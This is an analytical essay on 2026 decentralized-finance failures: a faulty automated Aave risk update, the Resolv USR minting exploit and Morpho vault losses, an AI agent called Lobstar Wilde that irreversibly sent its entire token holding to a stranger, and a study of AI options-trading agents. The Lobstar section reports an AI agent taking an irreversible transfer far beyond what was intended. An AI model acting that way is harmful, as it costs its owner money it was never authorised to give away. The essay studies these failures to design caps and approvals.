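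On 11 March, TokenLogic, a paid service provider to Aave, proposed that Aave's treasury refund the full loss plus one ether as a goodwill payment. Aave could not reverse the liquidations, so recovering any of the money from outside the treasury depended on the people who had received it.

The largest recovery, about 142 ether, came from payments made by liquidation bots. These bots compete by paying the firms that assemble blocks to place their transactions immediately after the event that makes them profitable. Under one such firm's default rules, most of that payment went back to the sender of the triggering transaction, a computer run for Chainlink, the company whose service had delivered the faulty update. Chainlink agreed to return the money to Aave. BGD Labs negotiated the return of another 42 ether from one of the traders. With Aave's own fee of 13 ether, these recoveries reduced the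 cost to the treasury to about 317 ether, or roughly $650,000.

Chaos Labs first estimated the treasury's cost at no more than 345 ether, compared with nearly 359 ether in TokenLogic's proposal. Chaos Labs seems to have subtracted Aave's 13 ether fee from a total that already excluded it.

Using the treasury meant that holders of Aave's token would pay for a contractor's error. One delegate supported an immediate refund but wanted the responsible firm to repay the treasury, arguing that contractors would otherwise have little financial reason to test their work thoroughly. Chaos Labs also stressed in its report that Aave had suffered no bad debt (loans no longer covered by their collateral). That is true but not very reassuring, because undervaluing collateral harms borrowers, not the lender.

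### Two explanations of the cause

Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk agree on the sequence of events but disagree about which part of the system was at fault. Chaos Labs' first report called the incident a configuration problem caused by different constraints in the smart contract, and said that neither CAPO nor its own engine had a design flaw. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* pointed out in reply that the contract's 3 per cent limit was known and fixed. In its view, the engine was supposed to produce updates that worked within that limit, so the root cause was the engine's inconsistent output.

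Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the system that produced the update in a follow-up to its *Post-Mortem*. It said the cause was a gap between the engine and the contract, which could arise only because nobody had refreshed the ratio for over a year. Closing that gap required a 6.1 per cent increase. wstETH normally grows by about 0.06 to 0.08 per cent a week, so regular updates would never have come near the limit.

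The evidence favours LlamaRisk's explanation. According to Rekt, the engine read the contract's limit and submitted 1.1919 itself, so it had enough information to detect that the ratio no longer matched the timestamp. An old snapshot was also foreseeable, because Chaos Labs had proposed the agent to address outdated snapshots, and the agent was most likely to encounter one when it first updated each asset. The contract was partly at fault, since it accepted a new timestamp without checking whether the resulting ceiling made sense.

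LlamaRisk had an interest in this diagnosis, because it was asking for a share of Chaos Labs' authority and soon took over that firm's work. It had also supported the proposal in 2025, when it warned that a badly set cap could fall below the true rate. But it was thinking of a growth limit that was too low, and it described the harm as reduced borrowing power, without mentioning that the same error could liquidate existing loans.

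### Testing an update before it takes effect

LlamaRisk's first recommendation was to simulate each update on a copy of the blockchain before sending it. The copy contains the real contract with its current ratio and limits, so the simulation would have produced the ceiling of 1.1939. Comparing that ceiling with the live rate of about 1.2288 would have been enough to reject the update. The error did not depend on chance or market conditions, so the simulation would have reproduced it every time.

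Chaos Labs said that it already tested its engine's output with simulations and rule-based checks, and that thousands of earlier updates had caused no trouble. Its tests had not covered such an old snapshot. Running the exact update against the contract's exact state avoids this weakness because nobody has to anticipate the dangerous scenario. The earlier updates were also weak evidence of safety, since this agent had made none of them. Rekt, citing another investigator, says that the engine had produced a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before anyone had connected the agent. If so, a routine comparison with the market rate would have revealed the fault before any borrower lost money.

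Chaos Labs promised to add a check to its engine that would block any ceiling below the current rate plus a margin for growth. This would address the fault directly, but a check inside the contract would be stronger because it would still work if the engine were faulty or compromised.

A forum participant suggested a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an abnormal fall in the capped price. Chaos Labs objected that CAPO must sometimes hold the price below the reported rate to reject an inflated price. The objection is sound if the breaker checks only whether the ceiling is below the rate. But software can distinguish an attack from what happened on 10 March by checking which number has just changed. In an attack the reported rate jumps above a steady ceiling, whereas on 10 March the ceiling dropped below a steady rate.

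### Testing the worst update the limits allow

LlamaRisk also proposed that, before Aave gives an agent any authority, an independent reviewer should work out what would happen if the agent made the most extreme update its limits permit. Outsiders can do this using only the public contract. This was important because Chaos Labs kept its engine's code private and LlamaRisk could see only the results on the blockchain.

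If the contract had accepted a new seven-day-old timestamp while the ratio stayed at 1.1572, the ceiling would have been about 1.159, nearly 6 per cent below the true rate. That error would have been about twice as large as the one that occurred. The example loan's health factor would have fallen to 0.96, and any similar loan with a health factor below about 1.06 could have been liquidated.

The test has to cover combinations of settings, because the danger appears only when the ratio and the timestamp both change. A reviewer who looked only at the ratio would have seen that the agent could raise it by at most 3 per cent, and a higher ratio normally loosens the ceiling. Reviewers would also need to consider several updates in a row, because small price changes every few days can eventually add up to a large one.

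### A second signer

LlamaRisk's third request was to co-sign important updates before execution. An independent signer who ran the simulation would have stopped this update, but one who only looked at the two new values might easily have approved them. The ratio was within its limit and the timestamp was the intended one. If signers had to approve hundreds of routine updates a month, they might also become as careless as the traders who dismissed Citigroup's warnings.

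There was no good reason to execute the agent's first update within seconds on 10 March. The snapshot had been out of date for more than a year, so waiting another day for a second signature would have added almost nothing to the risk of an attack. The extra loss from delay was close to zero and the loss from a mistake was about $1 million, so the rule for choosing between acting and waiting favoured waiting.

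This is the safeguard that Aave has clearly put into practice. LlamaRisk (2026) reported in April that it now shares control of the account used for manual changes with Aave Labs, the company that leads Aave's development, and that both must sign. BGD Labs and Chaos Labs previously shared control of the same account, but updates that the agents used to make on their own now go through it too. When a forum participant asked what would happen if the two signers disagreed about a critical change, LlamaRisk answered that it makes the recommendations and Aave Labs reviews their technical safety. This leaves unclear how they would resolve a deadlock.

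### After the agents stopped

Chaos Labs announced that it was leaving Aave within a month of the incident. The Defiant's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment* describes a dispute over money and control. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, said his company was generally willing to double Chaos Labs' budget to $5 million, but would not approve $8 million without evidence of the workload. He also opposed making Chaos Labs the sole risk manager.

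Chaos Labs' automated agents have published no updates since 8 April 2026. LlamaRisk took over their work by hand, including the CAPO snapshots. Any new checks Chaos Labs had added to its engine by then no longer protected Aave.

Updating Aave's settings by hand is difficult because there are so many. Chaos Labs said that Aave had grown to more than 250 markets on 19 blockchains, with hundreds of parameter updates a month. If each update took two people 30 minutes, 300 updates would take 300 person-hours a month. Some settings would have to wait for an update, as the wstETH snapshot had before March.

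Delay does the most harm for settings that must respond to sudden events. *[ARFC] Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* gives the example of a large depositor who withdraws without warning. Almost all of the remaining money is then out on loan, and other depositors may be unable to withdraw theirs. Aave responds by raising interest rates steeply to encourage repayment and attract new deposits, but if a person has to adjust the rate, waiting until the next morning may be too late.

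But automated responses can also be wrong. LlamaRisk found that in February 2026 Chaos Labs' interest-rate agent had lowered this steep part of the rate during a shortage of ether, when the agent should have raised it. The setting stayed below its published minimum for more than 125 hours.

Aave had previously given its agents less freedom than people in some areas. Under Chaos Labs' *[ARFC-Addendum]: Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification*, an agent could raise the limit on deposits or loans in a market by at most 30 per cent at a time, while human managers could double it. In markets below $5 million, people made all such changes. This division lets software handle routine growth and leaves unusual cases to people. Under the same principle, the 6.1 per cent correction would have gone to a person, and Chaos Labs included a version of it in its plans after the incident.

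LlamaRisk now wants to bring automation back. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* argues that manual updates are laborious and depend too much on a few people. Automation would start with principal tokens, which entitle the holder to a fixed payment on a set date. Their prices become more stable as that date approaches, so a fixed safety margin is too small at first and larger than necessary later. CAPO and several other functions would follow.

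In the proposed system, Aave's voters would own all the smart contracts, and the settings behind each calculation would be public. The price of a principal token could rise by any amount in one update, but could fall only by a limited amount within a set period. CAPO's rate limit instead restricted increases in the stored ratio and left borrowers exposed to a sudden fall in the price. LlamaRisk's tests used a maximum fall of 0.1 per cent. The same limit on the wstETH price would have left the example loan with a health factor of about 1.02. As with MakerDAO's delay, the system's price would lag behind a genuine fall in the market.

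The proposal would leave even less time for human review than the system that failed. It would publish and execute each update in a single transaction, whereas in March the two steps were one block apart. People would have to approve changes to the software, but not each update it makes. The contracts would check every update for timing, expiry, duplication and permitted range immediately before executing it. The March update passed its range check, so the system will also need to compare the new ceiling with the live exchange rate when LlamaRisk extends it to CAPO.

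## Resolv, March 2026: fast automated lending and a slow emergency stop

Twelve days after Aave's software undervalued sound collateral, other lending markets made the opposite mistake by continuing to value a collapsed token at one dollar. On 22 March 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to create about 80 million units of USR, a cryptocurrency issued by Resolv and designed to stay worth one dollar. The attacker sold enough of them to take out roughly $25 million. Minutes after USR lost more than 97 per cent of its value, an automated system began moving other people's deposits into a market that lent against USR. Resolv took almost three hours to halt its contracts.

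### How one key created 80 million tokens

About 102 million USR were in circulation before the attack. To obtain new USR, a customer deposited USDC, a widely used dollar-backed cryptocurrency, and a Resolv server then used a special key to tell a smart contract how many USR to create. OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026) explains that the contract checked only that the instruction came from the right key and that the amount met the customer's minimum. It had no maximum and did not compare the number of new tokens with the size of the deposit.

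Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack* summarizes Resolv's own investigation. The attackers obtained a contractor's login from another project, used it to enter Resolv's code repositories and stole credentials for its cloud servers. They eventually found an account that could change who was allowed to use the key. At 02:21 UTC they turned a deposit of 100,000 USDC into 50 million USR, and at 03:41 they created another 30 million.

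USR fell to 2.5 cents on the decentralized exchange Curve within 17 minutes of the first transaction, according to The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026). The $25 million came from the people and trading pools that bought the new tokens. Resolv could therefore truthfully say that its reserves were intact, but they were meant for about 100 million tokens and now had to back about 180 million.

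If the contract had limited new USR to the value of the deposit, the attacker would have received 100,000 tokens for 100,000 USDC and made no profit. According to OAK Research, 18 audits missed the weakness. A security researcher had reported it about a year earlier, but the report was outside the scope of the review because the attack it described required a compromised privileged key.

### A price fixed in code

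Many of the affected loans were on Morpho, a lending system in which each market accepts one type of collateral and lends one asset. Most depositors use a vault, which spreads their money over several markets. A firm called a curator chooses the markets and sets the limits. Morpho's chief executive, Paul Frambot, said that about 15 of roughly 500 vaults with deposits above $10,000 had significant exposure to Resolv's tokens, according to Coinlive.

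Several of these markets used an oracle that always valued USR at one dollar because its developers had written that price into the code. A fixed price protects borrowers from false alarms, and it would have prevented the liquidations that followed USDe's fall on Binance in October 2025. However, it works only while the token is really worth a dollar.

*Resolv USR Exploit* (2026), an anonymous analysis from the day of the attack, shows that the main USR markets let borrowers owe up to 91.5 per cent of their collateral's value. The lending software valued each USR at $1, so someone who bought 1,000 USR at 25 cents each paid $250 and could borrow up to $915 in USDC. A borrower who took the full amount and never repaid it made $665 and left the lenders with collateral worth $250. The trade was profitable at any market price below 91.5 cents. Liquidators could not intervene because the software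 also used the $1 price to decide which loans were unsafe.

### Why a failing market looked profitable

As at Aave, interest rates on Morpho rise as borrowers use up the available money. A lender's yield is roughly:

yield = interest rate paid by borrowers × share of the deposits on loan

In a hypothetical ordinary market, borrowers pay 5 per cent a year and have borrowed 90 per cent of the deposits, so lenders earn 4.5 per cent. In a failing market, people rush to borrow against worthless collateral until they have taken all the deposits. If the rate rises to 40 per cent, lenders appear to earn the full 40 per cent. A program that allocates money by yield will move it from the ordinary market to the failing one.

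The program wrongly leaves out the chance of losing the deposit. The extra 35.5 percentage points a year come to about 0.1 per cent a day. If a default would lose 80 per cent of the deposit, the move is worthwhile only when the chance of default is below about 0.12 per cent a day, equivalent to less than one default every two years. When USR was trading at 2.5 cents, borrowers had almost no reason to repay.

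Chaos Labs' *DeFi's Contagion Loop* says automatic allocation relies on three inputs: how heavily borrowers are using a market, the limits the curator has approved, and differences in yield. None of them reveals why people want to borrow. Robdog, who works on a product that insures against such losses, argues that automatic deposits should stop when every market for one type of collateral is fully borrowed, because this is a sign of a crisis.

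People had approved these markets in advance. Curators assess a market when they add it to a vault, and the software can then lend there until someone changes the settings. Even a recent review would not necessarily have helped. In a report published five days before the attack, the risk-management firm Steakhouse Financial wrote that Resolv "demonstrates institutional-grade rigor".

### How money reached the failing market

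Two explanations appeared within days. According to the first, the fault lay with Morpho's Public Allocator, a function that moves a vault's money into a market where borrowers want it. *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit*, by the analyst c4lvin (2026), explains that anyone can call this function, within limits the curator has set in advance. A borrower can therefore bring money into a market and borrow it immediately.

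By this account, borrowers had taken only about $4,900 from the main market when the attack began. At 02:41, vaults run by Gauntlet, a large curator, began sending money to the market and continued for about 90 minutes. Borrowers took each instalment as it arrived. The total reached about $6.2 million, 96 per cent of it from Gauntlet's vaults.

OAK Research first gave the same explanation. On 24 March, after help from the curator 9summits, it published a correction and gave forced deposits as the cause. Morpho lets anyone deposit money into a market in a vault's name without the curator's consent. *Security Considerations for Vault Curators*, published by Morpho, describes how an attacker can exploit this in Morpho's older type of vault.

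Suppose a vault holds $1 million from ordinary depositors and has lent nothing in the failing market. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker takes a $10 million flash loan and deposits $9 million in the vault, which buys 90 per cent of it.
2. The attacker puts the other $1 million into the failing market in the vault's name. The vault now appears to hold $11 million, and the attacker's share is worth $9.9 million.
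3. The attacker spends about $273,000 on USR at 25 cents and uses it as collateral to borrow the $1 million back.
4. The attacker withdraws $9.9 million from the vault's sound assets and repays the flash loan.

The attacker gains about $627,000. The ordinary depositors are left with $100,000 and a $1 million loan secured by tokens worth $273,000.

Many curators had responded to the attack by cutting their limit for USR markets to zero. That stopped their vaults from allocating more money there, but an outsider could still deposit in a vault's name. Morpho advises curators to close the vault to all new deposits, which prevents the first step.

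The evidence suggests that forced deposits and automatic allocation both occurred, at different times, and that automatic allocation moved most of the money. 9summits says it intervened at 03:00 but that 32 transactions bypassed its defences at 12:33, leaving it with $41,000 of bad debt. Re7 Labs, another curator, cut its limits to zero at about 03:00 and later reported the forced deposits to Morpho. These statements explain losses at vaults whose curators had already acted. Gauntlet's vaults were still open to automatic allocation from 02:41, so nobody needed to force money through them. Rekt's *Resolv Labs* also treats the two methods as successive phases, and OAK Research's own list of losses still attributes the $6.2 million to the Public Allocator.

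The forced deposits may also explain c4lvin's accusation that 9summits carried on supplying money for about ten hours. The attack on 9summits' vault came ten hours and 12 minutes after the first USR transaction. A forced deposit increases a vault's recorded lending just as a voluntary one does, so an observer could easily have mistaken one for the other.

The account of Gauntlet's transfers is less well corroborated than it appears, because c4lvin and Rekt both rely on Omer Goldberg. He founded Chaos Labs, which sells a competing risk service and whose own automated update had just liquidated Aave's borrowers. But Robdog also describes automated vaults adding money while other curators were cutting their limits. Gauntlet acknowledged limited exposure in a few high-yield vaults. EtherWorld's *Resolv Moves to Recovery Mode After Exploit Fallout* quotes Gauntlet's later statement about removing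 the failed markets, which doesn't explain how the money got into them.

Several points remain disputed:

- **Who triggered Gauntlet's transfers.** Chaos Labs describes them as driven by the curator, but borrowers could have called the function themselves. Gauntlet's limits permitted the transfers in either case.
- **Who borrowed the money.** OAK Research attributes the forced deposits to the original attacker. Robdog says the original attacker simply sold USR, and that other traders exploited the lending markets.
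- **Whether curators had a warning.** OAK Research says Morpho had already documented the danger, but it quoted the documentation two days after the attack. Re7's report to Morpho on the day suggests that at least one experienced curator didn't know about it.

Merlin Egalite, a co-founder of Morpho, said there was "no vulnerability in Morpho contracts", DL News reported. He was right in the sense that the contracts followed their code, but that was little help to a curator who believed that a limit of zero meant no new lending.

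### Response times and losses

The table counts time from the first unauthorized transaction at 02:21, except where it says otherwise.

| Organization | First effective or attempted protection | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| kpk, a curator | Automatic, in the same block as the trigger | No loss to depositors |
| Inverse Finance, a lender | Within 15 minutes | Bad debt of about 340,000 DOLA, its own dollar-linked token |
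| Fluid, a lender | About 30 minutes after USR began to fall | More than $10 million of potential bad debt |
| 9summits | About 39 minutes | Bad debt of $41,000 |
| Re7 | About 39 minutes | $223,000 compensation fund |
| Gauntlet | Nearly two hours | $4.37 million compensation fund |
| Resolv | Nearly three hours | About $25 million taken by the attacker |

The compensation figures come from The Defiant's *Re7 Labs Opens $223K USDC Compensation Pool for USR Exploit Victims*. They probably reflect depositors' losses better than the $6.2 million that OAK Research calls bad debt, because that sum matches the total supplied to the main market and some of the collateral still had value.

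Organizations that acted faster generally lost less, but the amounts they had at risk also differed. Fluid acted early and still faced the largest shortfall among the lenders because, according to *Resolv USR Exploit*, borrowers had already used nearly all existing wrapped USR as collateral there. Much of that shortfall was temporary. Resolv paid full value to redeem tokens that people had held before the attack, and Sentora's *The Resolv Hack* reports that Fluid had repaid about $70 million of related debt by 25 March.

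Gauntlet is best compared with the two curators that acted at 03:00, because all three lent in the same system. If Gauntlet's transfers were spread evenly over the 90 minutes, about a fifth of the money had been transferred by 03:00, and acting then would have saved the rest. c4lvin points out that Gauntlet's large share could also reflect looser limits or more money under management. A lower limit on transfers would have reduced the loss even with nobody awake to intervene.

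Inverse Finance had about $10 million of loans outstanding in its affected market. It paused the market, but liquidators could still sell the collateral, and the bad debt came to only about 3 per cent of the loans. If the market had used a price fixed at one dollar, the loans would have appeared healthy and could not have been liquidated.

kpk's result is the best advertisement for automation, though it is the firm's own account. DL News' *Onchain asset manager kpk declares ‘zero loss to depositors‘ after $23m Resolv* quotes kpk as saying that its system blocked new lending with "no manual intervention needed". The firm also had safer collateral. Its exposure was to RLP, a Resolv token that fell much less than USR, and in the largest RLP market the collateral was still worth more than five times the loans.

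### What an automatic pause could have saved

USR reached 2.5 cents at about 02:38, three minutes before money began to flow from Gauntlet's vaults. A program that compared the fixed price with the market price could have paused the vaults in time to prevent the transfers, at almost any sensible threshold. Morpho recommends such a kill switch, which closes a vault to new deposits when the two prices differ significantly.

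The benefit to Resolv is less certain. Rekt cites an estimate by the audit firm QuillAudits that a pause after the first transaction could have cut the loss to about $8 million. But the attacker already had 50 million tokens by then, and a pause on creating tokens would not by itself have stopped the attacker from selling them. Robdog counted 590 sales over six hours, which suggests that selling continued long after Resolv's contracts stopped.

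A hard limit inside the contract would have been more effective because it would have applied before the tokens were created. If Resolv had capped new USR at 1 per cent of the supply per hour, the attacker could have created about 3 million tokens in three hours instead of 80 million. Aave's rate limit made its error worse because it restricted only one of two linked settings, but a cap on new tokens does not depend on a second setting. Resolv now plans to add caps and price checks to its contracts, as well as automated pauses.

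### What a false pause costs

Pausing new lending costs a vault little. In the earlier example, the failing market paid 35.5 percentage points more than the ordinary one. If a false alarm kept $6 million out of a sound market with the same extra yield for two hours, depositors would lose about $490 in interest. Gauntlet's $4.37 million compensation fund would cover about 9,000 such mistakes, so pausing would be worthwhile even if the alarm were very unreliable. During a pause, borrowers might find less money available or pay more for it.

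Stopping other functions can do much more harm. According to Morpho's documentation, if an oracle stops supplying prices, lenders can still withdraw money that is not on loan and borrowers can still repay, but nobody can take out a new loan and liquidations stop. Stopping liquidations carries the same risk of bad debt as MakerDAO's circuit breaker.

A false pause could be worse still for an issuer such as Resolv. Holders value USR at a dollar partly because they can redeem it. If an unfounded alert suspended redemptions, people who needed cash would have to sell on the market, and their sales could cause the fall in price that the pause was meant to prevent. Resolv could reduce this risk by automatically stopping only the creation of tokens and letting a person decide whether to suspend redemptions, at least until the cause of the alert is clearer. Rekt reports that redemptions took only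 $0.5 million from the reserves before the pause in March.

### Approvals for stopping and for acting

Blockchain projects often protect money by requiring several signatures, so that a thief who steals one key cannot use it alone. Resolv's contracts required four signatures for an emergency pause but only one to create tokens, their most dangerous power. OAK Research says that all four signers had to agree to a pause.

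Collecting the signatures caused only part of the delay, about an hour according to c4lvin. If one signature had been enough, Resolv might have paused at about 04:15, still after the attacker created the last 30 million tokens at 03:41. Live Bitcoin News reports that Resolv's monitoring detected the first transaction in real time, but the team first looked for the attacker's route and shut down its own servers. Knight's staff had similarly searched for a fault in 2012 while their software kept trading. To prevent the second transaction, Resolv needed both an easier pause and a rule to use it before investigating.

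Some early accounts put the second transaction minutes after the first, and Sentora's *Market Incident Report* gives nine minutes. If the gap was that short, only an automatic stop could realistically have prevented the second transaction. Resolv's later time is more credible because the company had access to its own logs.

The table shows why the two powers should have different requirements. Its figures are based on two illustrative assumptions, that each signer has a 50 per cent chance of answering a night-time alarm within ten minutes and that each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year.

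| Signatures required | Chance that enough signers answer in time | Chance that a thief gains the power within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One signer with the only key | 50 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Any one of four | 94 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Any two of four | 69 per cent | 0.06 per cent |
| All four | 6 per cent | 0.000001 per cent |

The last column matters most for creating tokens, because misuse can cost millions while a delay only inconveniences customers. For an emergency stop, a slow response is usually more dangerous than misuse. Resolv used the arrangement in the first row for creating tokens and the one in the last row for its emergency stop.

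The figures in the last column are too optimistic when one deception can work on several people. Runtime Verification's *Kelp DAO Audit Passed, $292M Left Anyway* (2026) describes the theft of $285 million from Drift Protocol in April 2026, after attackers spent weeks deceiving the people whose signatures protected it. Extra signatures are therefore a poor substitute for a limit on how much the signers can move.

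YieldsAndMore, the account that first publicized the Resolv attack, proposed letting as many team members as possible pause the system on their own. This makes a quick response more likely but also gives thieves more keys to steal. With 20 keys, the chance that at least one is stolen in a year rises to about 18 per cent under the same assumptions.

An emergency stop that is easy to trigger can also be abused. A borrower close to liquidation could pause the market to avoid losing collateral. A trader who had bet against a token could suspend redemptions and profit from the panic. Managers could claim an emergency to keep customers from withdrawing. In 2020 MakerDAO considered removing its fast freeze, partly because someone might borrow enough votes to misuse it.

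Some systems deal with this by being easy to stop and harder to restart. After a $10 million theft in June 2025, a guardian at the lender Resupply (2025) immediately cut the affected market's debt limit to zero and paused withdrawals from an insurance pool. Only a formal vote could lift the pause. This prevented a hasty restart, but people with money in the pool had to wait for others to vote before they could withdraw it.

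The number of signatures required can instead depend on what the stop does. One could be enough to halt new tokens and new loans for six hours. Gathering signatures took an hour at Resolv, so six hours should leave ample time to approve a longer pause. Blocking withdrawals or liquidations could require two signatures. To prevent a thief from renewing the short pause indefinitely, the contract could refuse a second pause from the same key until other signers had confirmed the first.

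Freezing someone's tokens calls for more caution, because a mistaken or abusive freeze takes away that person's property. According to Sentora, Resolv had to wait 72 hours before it could block the attacker's addresses. The attacker still held about 36 million USR when the wait ended, so the delay did less damage than it might have.

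## Lobstar Wilde and the limits that trading platforms place on AI agents

Resolv's attacker needed a stolen key, but an AI agent can also give away money from a wallet it legitimately controls. On 22 February 2026, the agent Lobstar Wilde answered a stranger's plea for about $320 by sending him its entire holding of a token, about 52 million units. Later that year, several large retail platforms let customers connect AI agents to real trading accounts. The platforms rely on separate accounts, approvals and caps, which differ greatly in how well they limit losses.

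### A gift of 52 million tokens

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, built the agent with OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents. ForkLog reports that he gave it a crypto wallet on 20 February. The wallet held $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to HODL FM, the agent's goal was to turn this into $1 million by trading, and Pash told it to "make no mistakes".

Strangers soon created a token called Lobstar in the agent's name and gave the agent's wallet 5 per cent of the supply. When people on X begged for money, the agent began buying a few hundred dollars of Lobstar, sending them the tokens and posting a mocking reply. On 22 February a user known as Treasure David asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him about 52.4 million Lobstar and had no way to recall the transfer. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний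 ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* cites blockchain data showing that he sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for roughly $40,000.

Anyone can check the transfer and the sale on the blockchain, but the agent's intention is harder to establish. The only source for the claim that it meant to send four dollars is its own post on X. The request was for 4 SOL, about 80 times as much, and Pash's account also gives the larger figure. The agent wrote in the post that it had sent its "entire holdings", but ForkLog describes a transfer of meme coins only. The agent evidently had other money, since by Pash's account it was still paying strangers $500 each for small tasks later that day.

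### How the agent misread its balance

Pash published his explanation on 23 February, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He ruled out an attack and described a chain of ordinary software faults:

1. The agent's session crashed because it contained a tool name longer than 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected every further request.
2. Pash started a new session. The agent's saved files survived, but it had never written its token balance to a file.
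3. The agent read logs of its earlier conversations and resumed its habit of giving tokens to beggars. It did not recover the fact that its wallet already held 5 per cent of the supply.
4. It bought about $300 of Lobstar and checked its balance only afterwards. It treated the entire balance as the new purchase and sent all of it.

At the price implied by a $250,000 holding, $300 would have bought about 63,000 tokens. Checking the balance before and after the purchase would have shown a rise of about 0.1 per cent.

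Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* gives a different explanation, that the agent misplaced a decimal point and sent 52.4 million tokens instead of 52,439. ITC.ua mentions a similar theory from an X user, that the software read millions of tokens as thousands. Pash's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the agent sending its whole balance, which a misplaced decimal point would have caused only by coincidence, but it depends on his own reading of the session logs.

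*AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a machine-written summary from the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the transfer to a misread request. If Pash is right, the agent understood the request and misread its own wallet, so better language skills would not have prevented the loss.

Some users on X suspected a publicity stunt. The agent's wallet earned fees whenever people traded Lobstar, and Pash says the attention helped raise its value to more than $300,000 by the end of the day. That would be a motive, but it isn't evidence that anyone planned the transfer.

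### Why the reported values differ

The tokens were worth about $250,000 at the market price when the agent sent them. The price rose as the story spread, and at its peak the tokens were worth about $442,000, according to ITC.ua. Reports of a loss above $440,000 therefore use a price from after the transfer.

Both figures multiply the number of tokens by the price of a recent trade, which is misleading for a holding this large. Many crypto tokens trade through a pool that contains the token and another currency. In a common design, the pool's software keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so each sale lowers the price for the next. Ignoring fees, a seller receives:

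proceeds = value at the quoted price ÷ (1 + tokens sold ÷ tokens in the pool)

In an invented example, a pool holding 10 million Lobstar and $47,700 gives the same quoted price of just under half a cent. Selling 52.4 million tokens into it would raise only $250,000 ÷ 6.24, or about $40,000. Infobae also attributes the gap between the quoted value and the proceeds to the token's thin market.

The agent would have faced the same market, so it could not have quickly sold the tokens for $250,000 itself. The $40,000 is a better measure of the cash value it gave away at that moment, although a slower sale might have raised more.

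### What a cap would have changed

Pash's instruction to make no mistakes was only text for the model to follow. A hard limit in the wallet's software would have worked even if the agent forgot its balance, and it would not have required judging whether the uncle existed or whether the agent should give money to strangers.

The table applies four rules to the $250,000 holding at a constant token price. The last column assumes the agent keeps sending the largest amount each rule allows.

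| Rule | Largest single transfer | Total after 100 attempts in a day |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 per cent of the remaining balance per transfer | $2,500 | About $158,000 |
| $500 per transfer | $500 | $50,000 |
| $500 per transfer and $1,000 a day | $500 | $1,000 |

All four rules would have allowed the intended gift of about $320. The three caps would have rejected the transfer of 52.4 million tokens, which would have given the agent or Pash a reason to check the balance. A cap on each transfer offers much less protection if the agent can repeat the payment, so the cap needs a rate limit as well.

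A dollar cap also depends on the wallet's price feed. If the feed reported a tenth of the true price, a $500 cap would allow a transfer worth $5,000. A cap set as a share of the balance needs no price, but the amount it allows grows with the balance. Using both kinds of cap covers more errors than using either alone.

The wallet also needed a limit on how much it could hold. Pash supplied $50,000, but the strangers' gift of tokens put about five times as much at risk. Software could have moved any unexpected tokens, or any balance above $50,000, to a second wallet that the agent did not control.

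These caps could do harm in a real emergency. If a thief were about to gain control of the wallet, a limit of $1,000 a day would keep the agent from moving nearly all of the money to safety. The owner could avoid this by letting the agent send any amount to one backup address chosen in advance. A false alarm would then only move the money between the owner's wallets.

ITC.ua reports that Pash, discussing how to give an agent a lively personality, advised developers not to give it guardrails or tell it what it must not do. A cap enforced by the wallet wouldn't interfere with its personality, because the agent could still choose whom to help and what to say.

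### A study of 26 options-trading systems

A cap on the amount works for a simple transfer because the sender cannot lose more than it sends. But with some financial contracts, a trader can lose far more than the contract's size suggests. One such contract is the option, which gives its buyer the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price, usually until a set date. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) examines AI systems that trade options.

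A search of GitHub, a site where developers share code, found 765 projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 468, and reading them left 215 that met the study's criteria. Most were new and little used. Developers created 198 of them in 2026, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around one programming competition.

The researchers then chose 26 systems to score:

- all 8 interfaces they found that brokers and exchanges provide for AI agents;
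- both academic systems that met the criteria;
- all 7 open-source projects with at least 20 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity;
- 9 less popular projects, picked to cover a range of designs.

Each system received a score on 18 safeguards. A safeguard earned full marks only if code, settings or platform policy enforced it outside the language model. It earned partial marks if it was optional, if it depended on the model following an instruction, or if the agent could clear it itself.

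Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders. In 17 of these, the AI can do so without a mandatory human step. In 3, a person must approve every order in every configuration. In the other 2, fixed rules propose the trades and the AI model can only reject them. Some of the 17 have a confirmation step, but the agent can complete it alone or the customer can turn it off. At the broker tastytrade, for example, the agent must test an order before sending it, but it requests the test itself and uses the resulting token to place the order.

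Thirteen systems can take positions with unbounded losses. They include 6 of the 8 interfaces from brokers and exchanges and all 3 systems that require approval of every order.

The scores describe the most permissive documented setup, and many customers may use safer settings. They also depend on one coder assisted by AI models, and nobody has measured whether a second coder would agree. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

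### How one option sale can lose without limit

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and an agent sells one call option. The buyer pays $200 for the right to buy 100 shares at $105 each. If the price stays at or below $105, the buyer has no reason to use the option and the agent keeps the $200. Above that price, the agent's result at expiry is:

loss = (share price − $105) × 100 − $200

If the agent doesn't own the shares, the sale is "uncovered", and the agent has to buy the shares at the market price to deliver them. Its potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no maximum. The agent can cap the loss by also buying a call with a set price of $110, which costs $100 in this example.

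| Share price at expiry | Uncovered call | Call with protection at $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $105 or less | $200 gain | $100 gain |
| $120 | $1,300 loss | $400 loss |
| $150 | $4,300 loss | $400 loss |
| $300 | $19,300 loss | $400 loss |

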